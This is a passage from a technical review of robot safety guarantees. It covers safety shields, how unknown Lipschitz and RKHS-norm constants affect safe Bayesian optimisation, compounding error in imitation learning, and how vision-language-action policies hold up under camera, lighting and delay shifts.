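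In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule about hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. Under their approach, the monitor would instead set a moving keep-out zone with a clearance of 1 m, compared with 0.3 m for an ordinary collision risk. The robot would continue more slowly and by another route, as long as the action gate could maintain that distance.

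They support the word "necessary" with reasoning and examples, not experiments. They also concede that a monitor that is itself a large model may be slow and is hard to make independent, since large models often share training data. The action gate needs an accurate model as much as any other safety filter does, so the data problem remains.

Corsi and colleagues built a system of this general type, called FEARL. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A tiny network with two layers of 32 units receives these numbers together with readings from a safety sensor, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the command. The researchers verify that the tiny network obeys certain rules, for example that it never drives forward when an obstacle is close ahead. Each rule has to hold for every possible list of numbers, so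 a verified rule holds even if the large model completely misreads the scene.

The verification divides the small network's possible inputs into a certified region and a remainder, where a shield checks each command and replaces unsafe ones. In simulation, the shield eliminated all violations in three environments. It usually reduced task success only slightly, but with an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, success fell from 80.1% to 68.2% even though the shield changed only about 1% of the commands.

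For an indoor test on a real wheeled robot, the verification certified 77.1% of the input domain. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in five of 18 runs (27.8%). If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would occur in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so the shield very probably helped. By the same statistics as before, 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

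The certificate is a statistical guarantee that, with 97.6% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That is a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's time. If the robot visited all inputs equally, it would break a rule in at most 0.4% of steps, but the researchers' bound rises to 7.7% if it spends twenty times as long around some inputs as it would with equal visits.

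The rules also cover only the choice of command, not how the robot moves on the floor in response. This matters little for the simulated robot, which moves about 6 cm per step and can stop almost at once. For the braking robot at 3 m/s, "close ahead" would have to mean within its stopping distance, and somebody who knows how well the brakes work on the floor would have to supply that distance to the verifier.

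## Whether the constants behind a guarantee can be known

Counting trials requires no model of the robot, but nearly every proof in the earlier sections uses constants that describe it, such as a limit on how steeply the braking loss rises with speed. Critics say nobody can know these constants for a real robot before it runs. If they are right, the theorems are still correct, but an engineer can't tell whether they apply to a particular robot. Defenders reply that some constants are much easier to justify than others, and that data can supply part of the missing information.

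### A slope that nobody measured

In the original braking example, measurements at 0 and 1 m/s showed no loss of braking, and a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 gave a certified stopping distance of 2.37 m from 3 m/s. Suppose the true loss, in m/s², is

loss(v) = max(0, v − 1)

This function is zero at both measured speeds, so it fits the data perfectly. Above 1 m/s it has a slope of 1, twice the assumed limit. At 3 m/s the robot loses 2 m/s² of braking, while the certificate allowed for 1.1. Adding up the distance over the whole stop gives

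∫₀³ v/(3 − loss(v)) dv = 1/6 + 4 ln 3 − 2 = 2.56 m

A robot that starts to brake 2.37 m from the wall therefore hits it, even though it took its measurements on the same floor and both readings were accurate. Only the constant was wrong, and no measurement had shown this.

A larger constant would have been safe but overly conservative. With L = 1, the loss at 3 m/s could reach 2.1 m/s², and the certified distance grows to 5 m, almost twice what the robot needs. With L = 1.5, the possible loss exceeds the 3 m/s² that the brakes provide, so no distance can be certified.

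### The multiplier in a Gaussian process bound

Guarantees based on Gaussian processes need a less familiar constant. They rely on an error bound of the form

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β s(z)

where f is the unknown function, μ the predicted mean and s the standard deviation. The bound has to hold at every point z and after every new measurement, with a total probability of at least 1 − δ. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², a valid multiplier is

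β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

K is the matrix of similarities among the data points, so a designer who knows the noise variance can compute the square root. B is harder to determine, because it must be at least as large as the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the chosen similarity function, or kernel.

That space contains the functions one can build by adding up bumps. The kernel κ fixes the shape of a bump, and each bump has its own centre xᵢ and height αᵢ, which may be negative. The norm of such a sum is given by

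‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A function's RKHS norm is large if the function takes large values or changes quickly relative to the kernel's width. If two points are so close that their kernel similarity is 0.99, a function can equal 1 at both with a norm of about 1.0, but it needs a norm of at least 14.1 to equal 1 at one and −1 at the other.

The norm has a large effect on β. With δ = 1%, the square root is 3.0 before the robot has collected any data, and it grows as the robot collects more. For a function with a norm of 10, β is therefore at least 13.

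### What happens with β = 2

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined SafeOpt and its descendants, which tune a controller's settings by trying only those that seem safe. Every implementation they knew of replaced the β that the safety guarantee requires with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The 2016 quadrotor experiment used 2. Its success is evidence that 2 was adequate for that quadrotor, but SafeOpt's safety theorem doesn't cover those flights. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such constants can be useful, but they object that an engineer can find a good one only by trial and error, and SafeOpt is meant for robots that must avoid such errors.

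One test of how often a constant of 2 fails used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 on the range from −2 to 2. For each function, the test drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy samples, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the function stayed inside the band μ ± 2s. On average, the function left the band for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The samples all came from between 0 and 1, a quarter of the range, so many of the failures may lie where there were no data.

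A band that fails at some settings is harmless if the algorithm never tries them, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 20 trials per run. A run counts as unsafe if any trial falls below the safety threshold. The final score places the chosen setting on a scale from the threshold (0%) to the best possible value (100%).

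| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

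The figure of 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 comes from the worst of the 100 functions, and the average is much lower. But a guarantee has to hold for each function, and an engineer with one robot doesn't know whether its function is typical. With B = 2.5, the average of 0.86% is within the designer's 1% limit, yet one function had 1,338 unsafe runs where the guarantee permits 100. These are artificial functions of one variable, so the percentages don't predict failure rates for robots, but they show that a wrong constant can cause actual violations even when the kernel is right. In another test, a kernel with a length scale four times too long also led to unsafe trials.

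### Why engineers can't look up the norm

Mathematicians have many formulas for an RKHS norm. For common kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that weights the function's rapid variations most heavily. Fiedler and colleagues went through these formulas and found that, except in trivial cases, none turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, that the norm is currently "impossible to reliably bound" from established engineering knowledge.

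Guessing a very large norm doesn't solve the problem. When the guess was twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs in the table never started. Nobody has an intuition for these norms, so nobody can say whether 20 or 2,000 is a cautious guess for a particular robot. Papers still assume that the norm is known, including *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025).

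### Using only a slope and a noise limit

The replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. After a trial of setting a with the measured score y, it accepts another setting a′ as safe if

y − E − L |a − a′| ≥ h

As in SafeOpt, L is the Lipschitz constant of the score and h is the safety threshold. But the lower bound on the tested score is now y − E, where E is the largest possible noise, instead of a bound from the Gaussian process. If L and E are right, no trial is unsafe, by the same argument that bounded the braking loss. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which of the safe settings to try next, so a poor β can waste trials without making any of them unsafe.

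LoSBO had the best final score in the table and almost never got stuck. However, the researchers set its Lipschitz constant by measuring the test function's steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. That information isn't available for a real robot, and the experiments don't test a constant that is too low. In the earlier SafeOpt example, an L of 2 implied that gains from 0.7 to 1.3 were safe. If the true limit were 4, only gains from 0.85 to 1.15 would be certain to be safe. LoSBO also lacks a proof that it explores well. Its designers suspect that there are cases where it doesn't, though they haven't encountered one.

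Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope and noise limits are also unknown, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Fiedler and colleagues reasonably answer that the person who must vouch for a Lipschitz constant can at least interpret it. For example, a brake engineer can discuss how much braking the robot loses for each extra metre per second and look for physical causes of a steeper loss, but nobody could discuss a norm of 10 in this way.

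The answer is weaker when the function is a controller's score, because such scores can drop sharply after a small change in the controller. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a factor a at every step. Starting from a distance of 1, after 100,000 steps the distance is 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. A Lipschitz constant that holds on both sides of a = 1 would be so large that LoSBO could hardly move from its starting point.

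### Estimating a constant from samples

Data can't reveal the constant for an unrestricted function, because Huang and colleagues' bump argument applies to the constant as well as to the prediction. If the robot measures its braking loss at speeds 0.1 m/s apart, a spike 1 m/s² high between two of them has a slope of 20 and changes neither reading. Closer spacing doesn't help, because a spike of the same height could still fit between two readings and would be even steeper.

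The norm behaves the same way. Let s now stand for the function with the smallest norm that passes through a set of noise-free samples. Then

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

The first term on the right is computable. The second comes from a function that is zero at every sample, so the samples do not bound it from above. Finite data therefore give only a lower bound on the norm, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Any method that estimates an upper bound must assume something about what happens between the samples.

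A common method for estimating Lipschitz constants extrapolates from the steepest slopes in the data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), which treats the constant as critical prior knowledge, describes a version that draws many random pairs of data points, records the largest slope among them, and repeats this many times. It then fits a probability distribution to the recorded slopes and takes the upper end as the estimate. In the braking example, every pair would have a slope of zero, so the estimate would also be zero. Noise can instead make the estimate too high, because two readings 0.01 m/s apart, each with an error of up to 0.1 m/s², can suggest a slope of 20.

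*Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* (2025) includes a convergence result for a method of this kind, in which the estimate reaches the true constant only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Yet *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) cites such methods to justify assuming a known constant. A guarantee that takes its constant from a finite sample is only as certain as the estimate, even if it is called deterministic. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that, on a real robot, the trials used to estimate the constant would already have to be safe.

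### Random functions that fit the data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) instead estimates the RKHS norm while the robot is being tuned. Its algorithm generates thousands of random functions that match the measurements to within the noise and vary freely elsewhere. The norm of each function is known from its construction. The algorithm averages these norms, adds a statistical margin, and uses the result as B. More data constrain the random functions further, so the estimate tightens. For a function with a true norm of 1, the estimate was 5.71 with five samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

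The remaining assumption is that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the samples are few and the designer has limited the random bumps to small heights. They left proving the resulting algorithm's safety to later work.

The 2025 method supplies that proof. It sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest (just under 80 at most with the experiments' settings) and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate. The estimate is high enough with 90% probability, and that claim holds with 99% confidence. Combined with a 99% error bound, this gives a guaranteed probability of about 89% that a run has no unsafe trials, which is modest for a robot that must not crash.

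In practice the method did better than that. It underestimated the norm for only two of 200 test functions, although the test favored it because these functions were random sums of bumps much like the ones the method generates. The researchers also trained controllers for six simulated robots and vehicles, changed the simulation, for example by adding wind, and used the method to correct the controllers. It improved all six without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when given a low guess for the norm, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when given a high one. On a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, the method tuned two gains in 30 trials, all of them safe.

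The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed, that nobody has access to the process that produced it, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about which functions are likely. The designer now has to guess a distribution instead of a number, which is an improvement because the data can correct part of the guess. But the distribution may poorly represent a robot with an unusual fault, such as brakes that weaken only above 1 m/s.

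Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use smoothness instead of random functions. If f is somewhat smoother than the space requires, ‖s‖² approaches ‖f‖² at a regular rate as the samples get denser, so ‖f‖² can be estimated by extrapolation. Suppose ‖s‖² is 16, then 20, then 22 as the spacing is halved each time. If the gaps between these values keep halving, ‖s‖² approaches 24, which gives a norm of about 4.9. If the values keep growing without levelling off, f does not belong to the space.

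This method needs noise-free samples that are safe to collect anywhere. It therefore suits a function that exists on a computer, such as a slow controller that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation, but not a robot's unknown dynamics. The samples must also be dense enough for the regular pattern to appear, and even then the method would miss a feature narrower than the finest spacing between samples.

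### Allowing a fixed share of failures

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that needs neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. It adjusts β after every trial, much as adaptive conformal prediction adjusts an error bound. β depends on e, a running total of the violations in excess of a target rate. β is 0.67 when e is 0.5 and 1.96 when e is 0.95. When e reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may try only the settings that the designer knew to be safe at the start.

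Because of this fallback, the limit on unsafe trials holds over the planned number of trials, not just as a long-run average. If the tolerated rate is 10%, at most five of 50 planned trials are unsafe, whatever the shape of the unknown function. The designer still needs at least one setting that is certainly safe, and the robot must be able to tell whether a trial was safe. If the robot's safety measurements are noisy, the designer also needs a bound on how often large errors occur, and the limit holds only with a chosen probability.

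Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, extend the method to cases where nobody can observe safety directly, because it means doing nearly as well as an established treatment would have done. They estimate the established treatment's outcome from earlier data and lower the tolerated rate to allow for errors in the estimate. An engineer who wants a new controller to do no worse than the old one has a similar problem.

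Whether five failures in 50 trials are acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. The method is attractive for a gripper that drops foam blocks, because it removes the most troublesome assumption, but each time the braking robot fails, it hits the wall.

### Constants that a test can refute

All of these replies still need an assumption, so in practice it matters which assumptions somebody can check. Physics is the best source for a constant when it applies. Fiedler and colleagues also suggest high-fidelity simulation, where an engineer can try unsafe settings and sample as densely as necessary. The resulting constant describes the simulator, so the engineer has to compare the simulator with the robot before relying on that constant. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) has the same limitation. It recomputes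 local Lipschitz constants at every step by slightly changing the inputs to its dynamics model, so the constants won't reflect any effect that the model lacks.

Measurements on the robot can also expose a Lipschitz constant that is too low. Any two readings of the braking loss imply that

L ≥ (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E) / |vᵢ − vⱼ|

Suppose the robot raises its test speed gradually instead of going straight from 1 to 3 m/s. At 1.7 m/s the true loss is 0.7 m/s², so with noise of up to 0.1 the reading is at least 0.6. Given the zero reading at 1 m/s, L must be at least 0.57, which refutes the assumed 0.5. The test is safe because the robot needs 0.53 m to stop from 1.7 m/s and the original certificate allows 0.57 m. The certificate first fails at about 2.6 m/s, so a gradual test would have caught this mistake in time. It could still miss an abrupt brake failure just above the last speed tested.

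More measurements also make a cautious constant affordable. The table shows the certified stopping distance from 3 m/s if every reading is zero.

| Assumed L | Readings at 0 and 1 m/s | Readings at 0, 1 and 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.37 m | 1.78 m |
| 1.0 | 5.00 m | 2.09 m |
| 1.5 | No certificate | 2.54 m |

With two readings, doubling the constant more than doubles the distance, so engineers are strongly tempted to choose a low value. With three readings, doubling it adds only 31 cm, so an engineer who is unsure of the slope can assume two or three times the best guess and still have a useful robot.

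## Whether more data removes distribution shift

Extra readings let the braking robot use a more cautious constant, but no number of dry-floor readings could prepare it for a wet floor. Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. Some expect a large enough data set to leave few conditions unfamiliar. Others think it matters more which data engineers collect and how the controller acts, and that ten times more of the same data may barely reduce the shift. Imitation learning is a good place to start because a short calculation can separate the two effects.

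### Fifty small errors

Suppose a controller copies an expert who drives along a path. Let e be the robot's distance from the path, ε the deviation that the copy's own mistakes add at each step, and ρ the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks. Then

e′ = ρe + ε

and a robot that starts on the path is off by ε(ρᵀ − 1)/(ρ − 1) after T steps. After 50 steps the error is about 10ε if ρ = 0.9 and about 1,160ε if ρ = 1.1.

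More demonstrations reduce ε, the copy's error on the expert's own path. They may not improve ρ, which depends on what the copy does after leaving the path, because an expert who never leaves the path provides no examples of how to return.

If quadrupling the demonstrations halves ε, a robot with ρ = 1.1 needs about 13,700 times as many demonstrations as one with ρ = 0.9 to have the same error after 50 steps. At ρ = 1.1, large deviations double about every seven steps, so quadrupling the data delays the same error by only about seven steps.

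DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses controller-induced shift by collecting training examples from the learned controller's own runs. Engineers train a controller on the expert's demonstrations, let it drive the robot, and ask the expert what command they would have given in each state it reached. They add the answers to the data, retrain and repeat. This requires letting an unfinished controller drive the robot, which is a problem if early mistakes are dangerous.

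### Two robots with the same demonstrations

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors can compound even when the robot is stable. The learner receives demonstrations from a smooth, deterministic expert, doesn't know the dynamics, and cannot practise or query the expert. The robot is stable in the strong sense that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control.

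The core of the proof is a pair of robots that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With one choice of the proof's free parameter, the state variable p follows one of two rules:

robot 1: p′ = 1.5p + 0.75q + u

robot 2: p′ = −0.875p + 0.75q + u

Here q is a second state variable, and u is the command that acts on p. Robot 1 is stable without commands because p also pushes q in the opposite direction, and q then pushes p back.

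In the relevant demonstrations, p is always zero and both experts apply u = −0.75q. A smooth copy therefore applies roughly u = ap − 0.75q near the path, but the demonstrations give no information about a. At each step, p is multiplied by 1.5 + a on robot 1 and by a − 0.875 on robot 2. Robot 1 is stable only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and robot 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. The ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise, a = −0.3125, increases the size of p by about 19% per step on both robots, so a small initial error in p grows more than 5,000-fold in 50 steps.

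The copy makes a stable robot unstable. It reproduces −0.75q and so removes the link through which q corrected p on robot 1. The expert compensates with its own correction, but that correction never appears in the demonstrations.

The full proof adds a region where the expert's command is a curved function that finite data determine only approximately, which supplies the initial error. For at least one system in the resulting family,

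error in operation ≥ constant × min{1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

H is the number of steps, and εₙ is the error, up to a constant, that a learner can achieve on the expert's states with n demonstrations. L and M limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy. For 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. More demonstrations still help by reducing εₙ, but the reduction has to offset a factor that grows exponentially with H.

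The bound applies to any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, if the resulting policy is "simple". A simple policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random variation in every state. If the robot can be unstable without control, a similar bound with 2ᴴ applies to every policy.

These worst-case results depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a designer who knew the dynamics could consider only policies that stabilise the robot. In practice, designers usually have partial knowledge of the dynamics.

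### Policies and data that escape the bound

A one-variable example shows why a more complicated policy can help. Suppose that at each step the deviation x becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is the command, and the designer doesn't know which. Any fixed rule u = kx makes the deviation grow in at least one of the two cases. A policy that alternates between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x cancels the deviation within two steps in both cases, and a 1 cm deviation never exceeds 2.2 cm. A policy with memory could identify the sign of the 1.1x term from its first step. A policy that chose between the two commands at random would cancel the deviation with probability one half at each step.

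Popular robot policies have some of this flexibility. A diffusion policy generates commands by starting from random numbers and removing noise in stages, so its randomness can vary with the state. In a simulation of the hard system, diffusion policies did better than a policy trained by ordinary copying, whose error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in operation rose. Random commands did better than any learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless the controller interferes consistently.

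Better data can also keep errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary copying avoids this growth if the expert stabilises the robot and the expert's states are spread smoothly enough around the path, even if the robot isn't stable on its own. The multiplier in their error bound then grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

### Commands in chunks and noisy demonstrations

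*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) turned these escapes into two practical remedies. The first, action chunking, changes how the controller acts without changing the data. The controller plans several commands from one measurement and executes them all before taking another.

Executing commands without looking sounds reckless, but it helps when the robot is stable by itself. Suppose deviations shrink to 80% per step without feedback. Suppose too that the planned commands react to a deviation with a gain of at most 1, and that this reaction fades at the same rate. Over a chunk of ℓ steps, the deviation changes by a factor of at most

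0.8^ℓ + ℓ × 0.8^(ℓ−1)

The factor is 1.8 for one step, so repeated reactions could make the deviation grow. It is 0.30 for 20 steps because the robot's own stability has had time to reduce the deviation.

The theorem requires stable dynamics, a limit on how sharply the policy's output changes with its input, and planned commands that would stabilise some model of the robot, even an inaccurate one. If the robot executes commands in long enough chunks, its error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not grow with the length of the task. But until the robot finishes a chunk, it cannot react to a person who steps in front of it.

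The second remedy works for robots that are unstable on their own, provided that the expert stabilises them and that the dynamics and policies are smooth. Engineers add random noise to the expert's commands as the robot executes them, but record the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off the path, mostly in the directions in which a copy's mistakes would also push it, and the recordings show how the expert recovers. With half the runs noisy and half clean,

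squared error in operation ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × squared error on the mixed data

for T steps and noise of size σ. Larger noise is better until the robot's curved dynamics make the approximation behind the proof fail. The clean runs are necessary because noise alone can shift the average path away from the one the robot should follow.

All the experiments were simulated. When an arm was trained on 100 expert runs to hang up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of commands greatly improved its success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first command helped much less. The arm's low-level controller tracked position commands, which gave the arm the required stability. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a running robot without that stability.

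On HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, which needs repeated rounds. At the largest noise level, each command changed by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording the intended commands improved the learned controller, but recording the noisy ones ruined it. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

These results suggest that the kind of data matters, at least for controller-induced shift. They are less useful for choosing a noise level on real hardware, because a simulated expert can tolerate large random pushes, but noise on a real robot leaves it less room within its limits, as it did for Dean and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also warn that simple random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

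How a controller acts during training also matters in reinforcement learning. *SAFTER* keeps its safety filter active while a four-legged robot learns, and its learning rule accounts for how the filter changes each command. The robot reached 90% success in training with 30.6% fewer steps of experience than the same learner without a filter. When the researchers kept the filter but stopped accounting for its changes in the learning rule, success in a strongly altered simulated environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, and this drop was not due to a difference in the amount of experience.

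### Altered scenes for large policies

The proofs concern small systems with a measured state. Vision-language-action models take camera images as input and are trained on far more data, so for them the question is mostly experimental. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered seven conditions, one at a time, in a standard set of simulated arm tasks called LIBERO. π0, a well-known vision-language-action model, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 79.6% with altered lighting, 70.4% with a new layout, 61.0% with reworded instructions, 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% with a different starting pose of the arm.

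Some apparent robustness was misleading. The OpenVLA-OFT model performed well with reworded instructions, but on one group of tasks it did nearly as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object.

The researchers then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. The table compares the retrained version with *ΔWAM* (2026), a different model trained with more weight on errors in directions that respond to the robot's actions.

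| Altered condition | OpenVLA-OFT | Retrained on varied data | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| All seven conditions | 67.9% | 79.5% | 87.8% |

Varied data nearly solved the camera problem but did little for the starting pose. The model with the different training objective showed almost the reverse pattern. Part of the reason may be that moving the camera leaves the correct commands unchanged, while a new starting pose calls for different movements. The models also differ in other ways, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

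A robot can also recognise an object in a new place and still fail at the task. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), success fell after objects moved, even though the simulator marked their new positions correctly for the policy, because the part of the model that generates movements could not adapt well enough. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Colosseum V2* that this pattern is general, since vision and language benefit from internet-scale data while movement still depends on comparatively little robot data. Results for a humanoid carrying a box fit this pattern. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), the score of π0.5, the successor to π0, fell by 10 points in dim light but by 30 when the target table moved 30 cm.

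LIBERO-Plus includes some harsh tests, such as moving the camera by as much as 75° around the scene, far more than an accidental knock would. But none of its seven conditions changes friction, payload or motor strength, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a robot would perform on a wet floor.

### A late command and a moved camera

Testing one change at a time can also miss dangerous cases. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) ran π0.5 through 4,000 simulated episodes. They combined four camera positions with five delays between an image and the commands computed from it, and used the same 200 starting situations and random numbers for every combination. An episode counted as a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons of force.

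| Condition | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera, no delay | 97% | 4.5% |
| Original camera, 400 ms delay | 92% | 8.0% |
| Camera moved 60°, no delay | 57% | 21.5% |
| Camera moved 60°, 400 ms delay | 6% | 58.5% |

If the two effects added up, the last violation rate would be 25%. The actual rate was 33.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43 points. The excess was already 16.5 points at 200 ms, and π0.5 takes 221 ms to compute a chunk of commands on a consumer graphics card.

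Two changes that are harmless on their own can together cause a collision. Suppose the braking robot starts to brake 3 m from the wall at 3 m/s. It needs 1.5 m to stop on the dry floor and 2.5 m on the wet one. A 0.2-second delay adds 0.6 m, which is harmless on the dry floor but brings the total on the wet floor to 3.1 m, so the robot hits the wall.

The study covers one policy and one group of tasks, with an emulated delay and none of the methods that compensate for it. A 60° shift is also large. Even so, the study weakens the idea that a data set can cover each condition separately. Fei and colleagues likewise found that changing two conditions together reduced success by more than their separate effects would predict. Covering every combination instead would mean covering 78,125 cases for seven conditions with five levels each.

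Chunking, in which the robot executes several commands from each plan, makes this trade-off harder. π0.5 executed ten commands from each plan at 20 commands a second, so the last one relied on information that was 450 ms old even without any added delay. Longer chunks can stop an imitation-trained policy from amplifying its own errors, but they also make the robot act on older information.

### What newer methods address

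Supporters of broad data can reply that the 2025 results are out of date. In November 2026, *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus with a fairly small model. The training mixture includes about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, recordings of people's hands, and still images that the researchers turned into examples of where the robot should move. The images add objects, viewpoints and arrangements that the robot recordings lack, so they mainly address environmental shift in how the scene looks and where things are. The researchers say the images cannot replace data on contact and dynamics.

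Data quantity alone may not fully explain this impressive result, because Liang and colleagues also expressed all movements relative to the camera, and performance fell when they mixed in movements relative to the robot. On another benchmark, their model scored 74.0% when trained on clean scenes and tested on randomised ones, and 95.3% when the training also included randomised scenes. Examples of the relevant variation seem to have helped even after thousands of hours of general training.

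Training on the robot's own errors, as DAgger does, addresses controller-induced shift because the data come from states that the current policy reaches. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) concentrates training near the boundary between success and failure. With 50 real demonstrations, the policy completed tasks on a real arm from varied starting positions under dimmer light and with a changed background. The published examples are selected runs, so they show that the policy can succeed under these conditions but not how often it does.

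Online adaptation updates the policy during use and is the most natural response to unforeseen environmental changes. *Juno* (2026) tests it with camera noise and changing light. Without adaptation, its policy succeeded in 15 of 20 real trials with a new background, and adaptation brought further gains under more severe changes. Like adaptive conformal prediction, online adaptation can respond only after the robot has encountered the new condition, and each update requires new calibration runs.

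### Separating quantity from coverage

The retraining experiment by Fei and colleagues cannot settle the dispute, because it increased both the number of runs and their variety. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They rendered 2,000 simulated demonstrations again from other camera positions, which changed the images but not the robot's movements.

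π0.5 trained on the original camera succeeded in 16.8% of tests with moved cameras. With the re-rendered images it succeeded in 79.8%. An extra training term, which penalised the policy for responding differently to two views of the same moment, raised this to 87.2%. When the researchers deliberately compared views of different moments, success fell to 25.8%, so the gain came from matching the right pairs. On a real robot with a camera position missing from the training data, success rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

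These percentages are not comparable with other LIBERO-Plus scores because the researchers hid the wrist camera's image. Still, they are strong evidence that coverage can matter even without new robot experience, and that how the policy learns from the same images also matters. The study did not include a policy trained on many more demonstrations from the original camera, so it doesn't measure the effect of quantity alone.

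A fuller experiment would train the same policy, for the same number of steps, on three data sets: 2,000 demonstrations from one camera, 20,000 from that camera, and 2,000 divided among ten cameras. All three policies would then be tested on the same tasks from new camera positions. The second policy should close most of the performance gap if the quantity of data matters most, but the third should do better with a tenth of the data if coverage matters more. Repeating the experiment with different chunk lengths would show how much the results depend on the way the controller acts, and counting safety violations as well as successes would show which failures are dangerous.

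The camera version takes little work to run in a simulator, since the experimenters can reuse the old demonstrations with new images. A version for wet floors would take more work because the correct commands change with the floor, so the experimenters would need new demonstrations for each surface.
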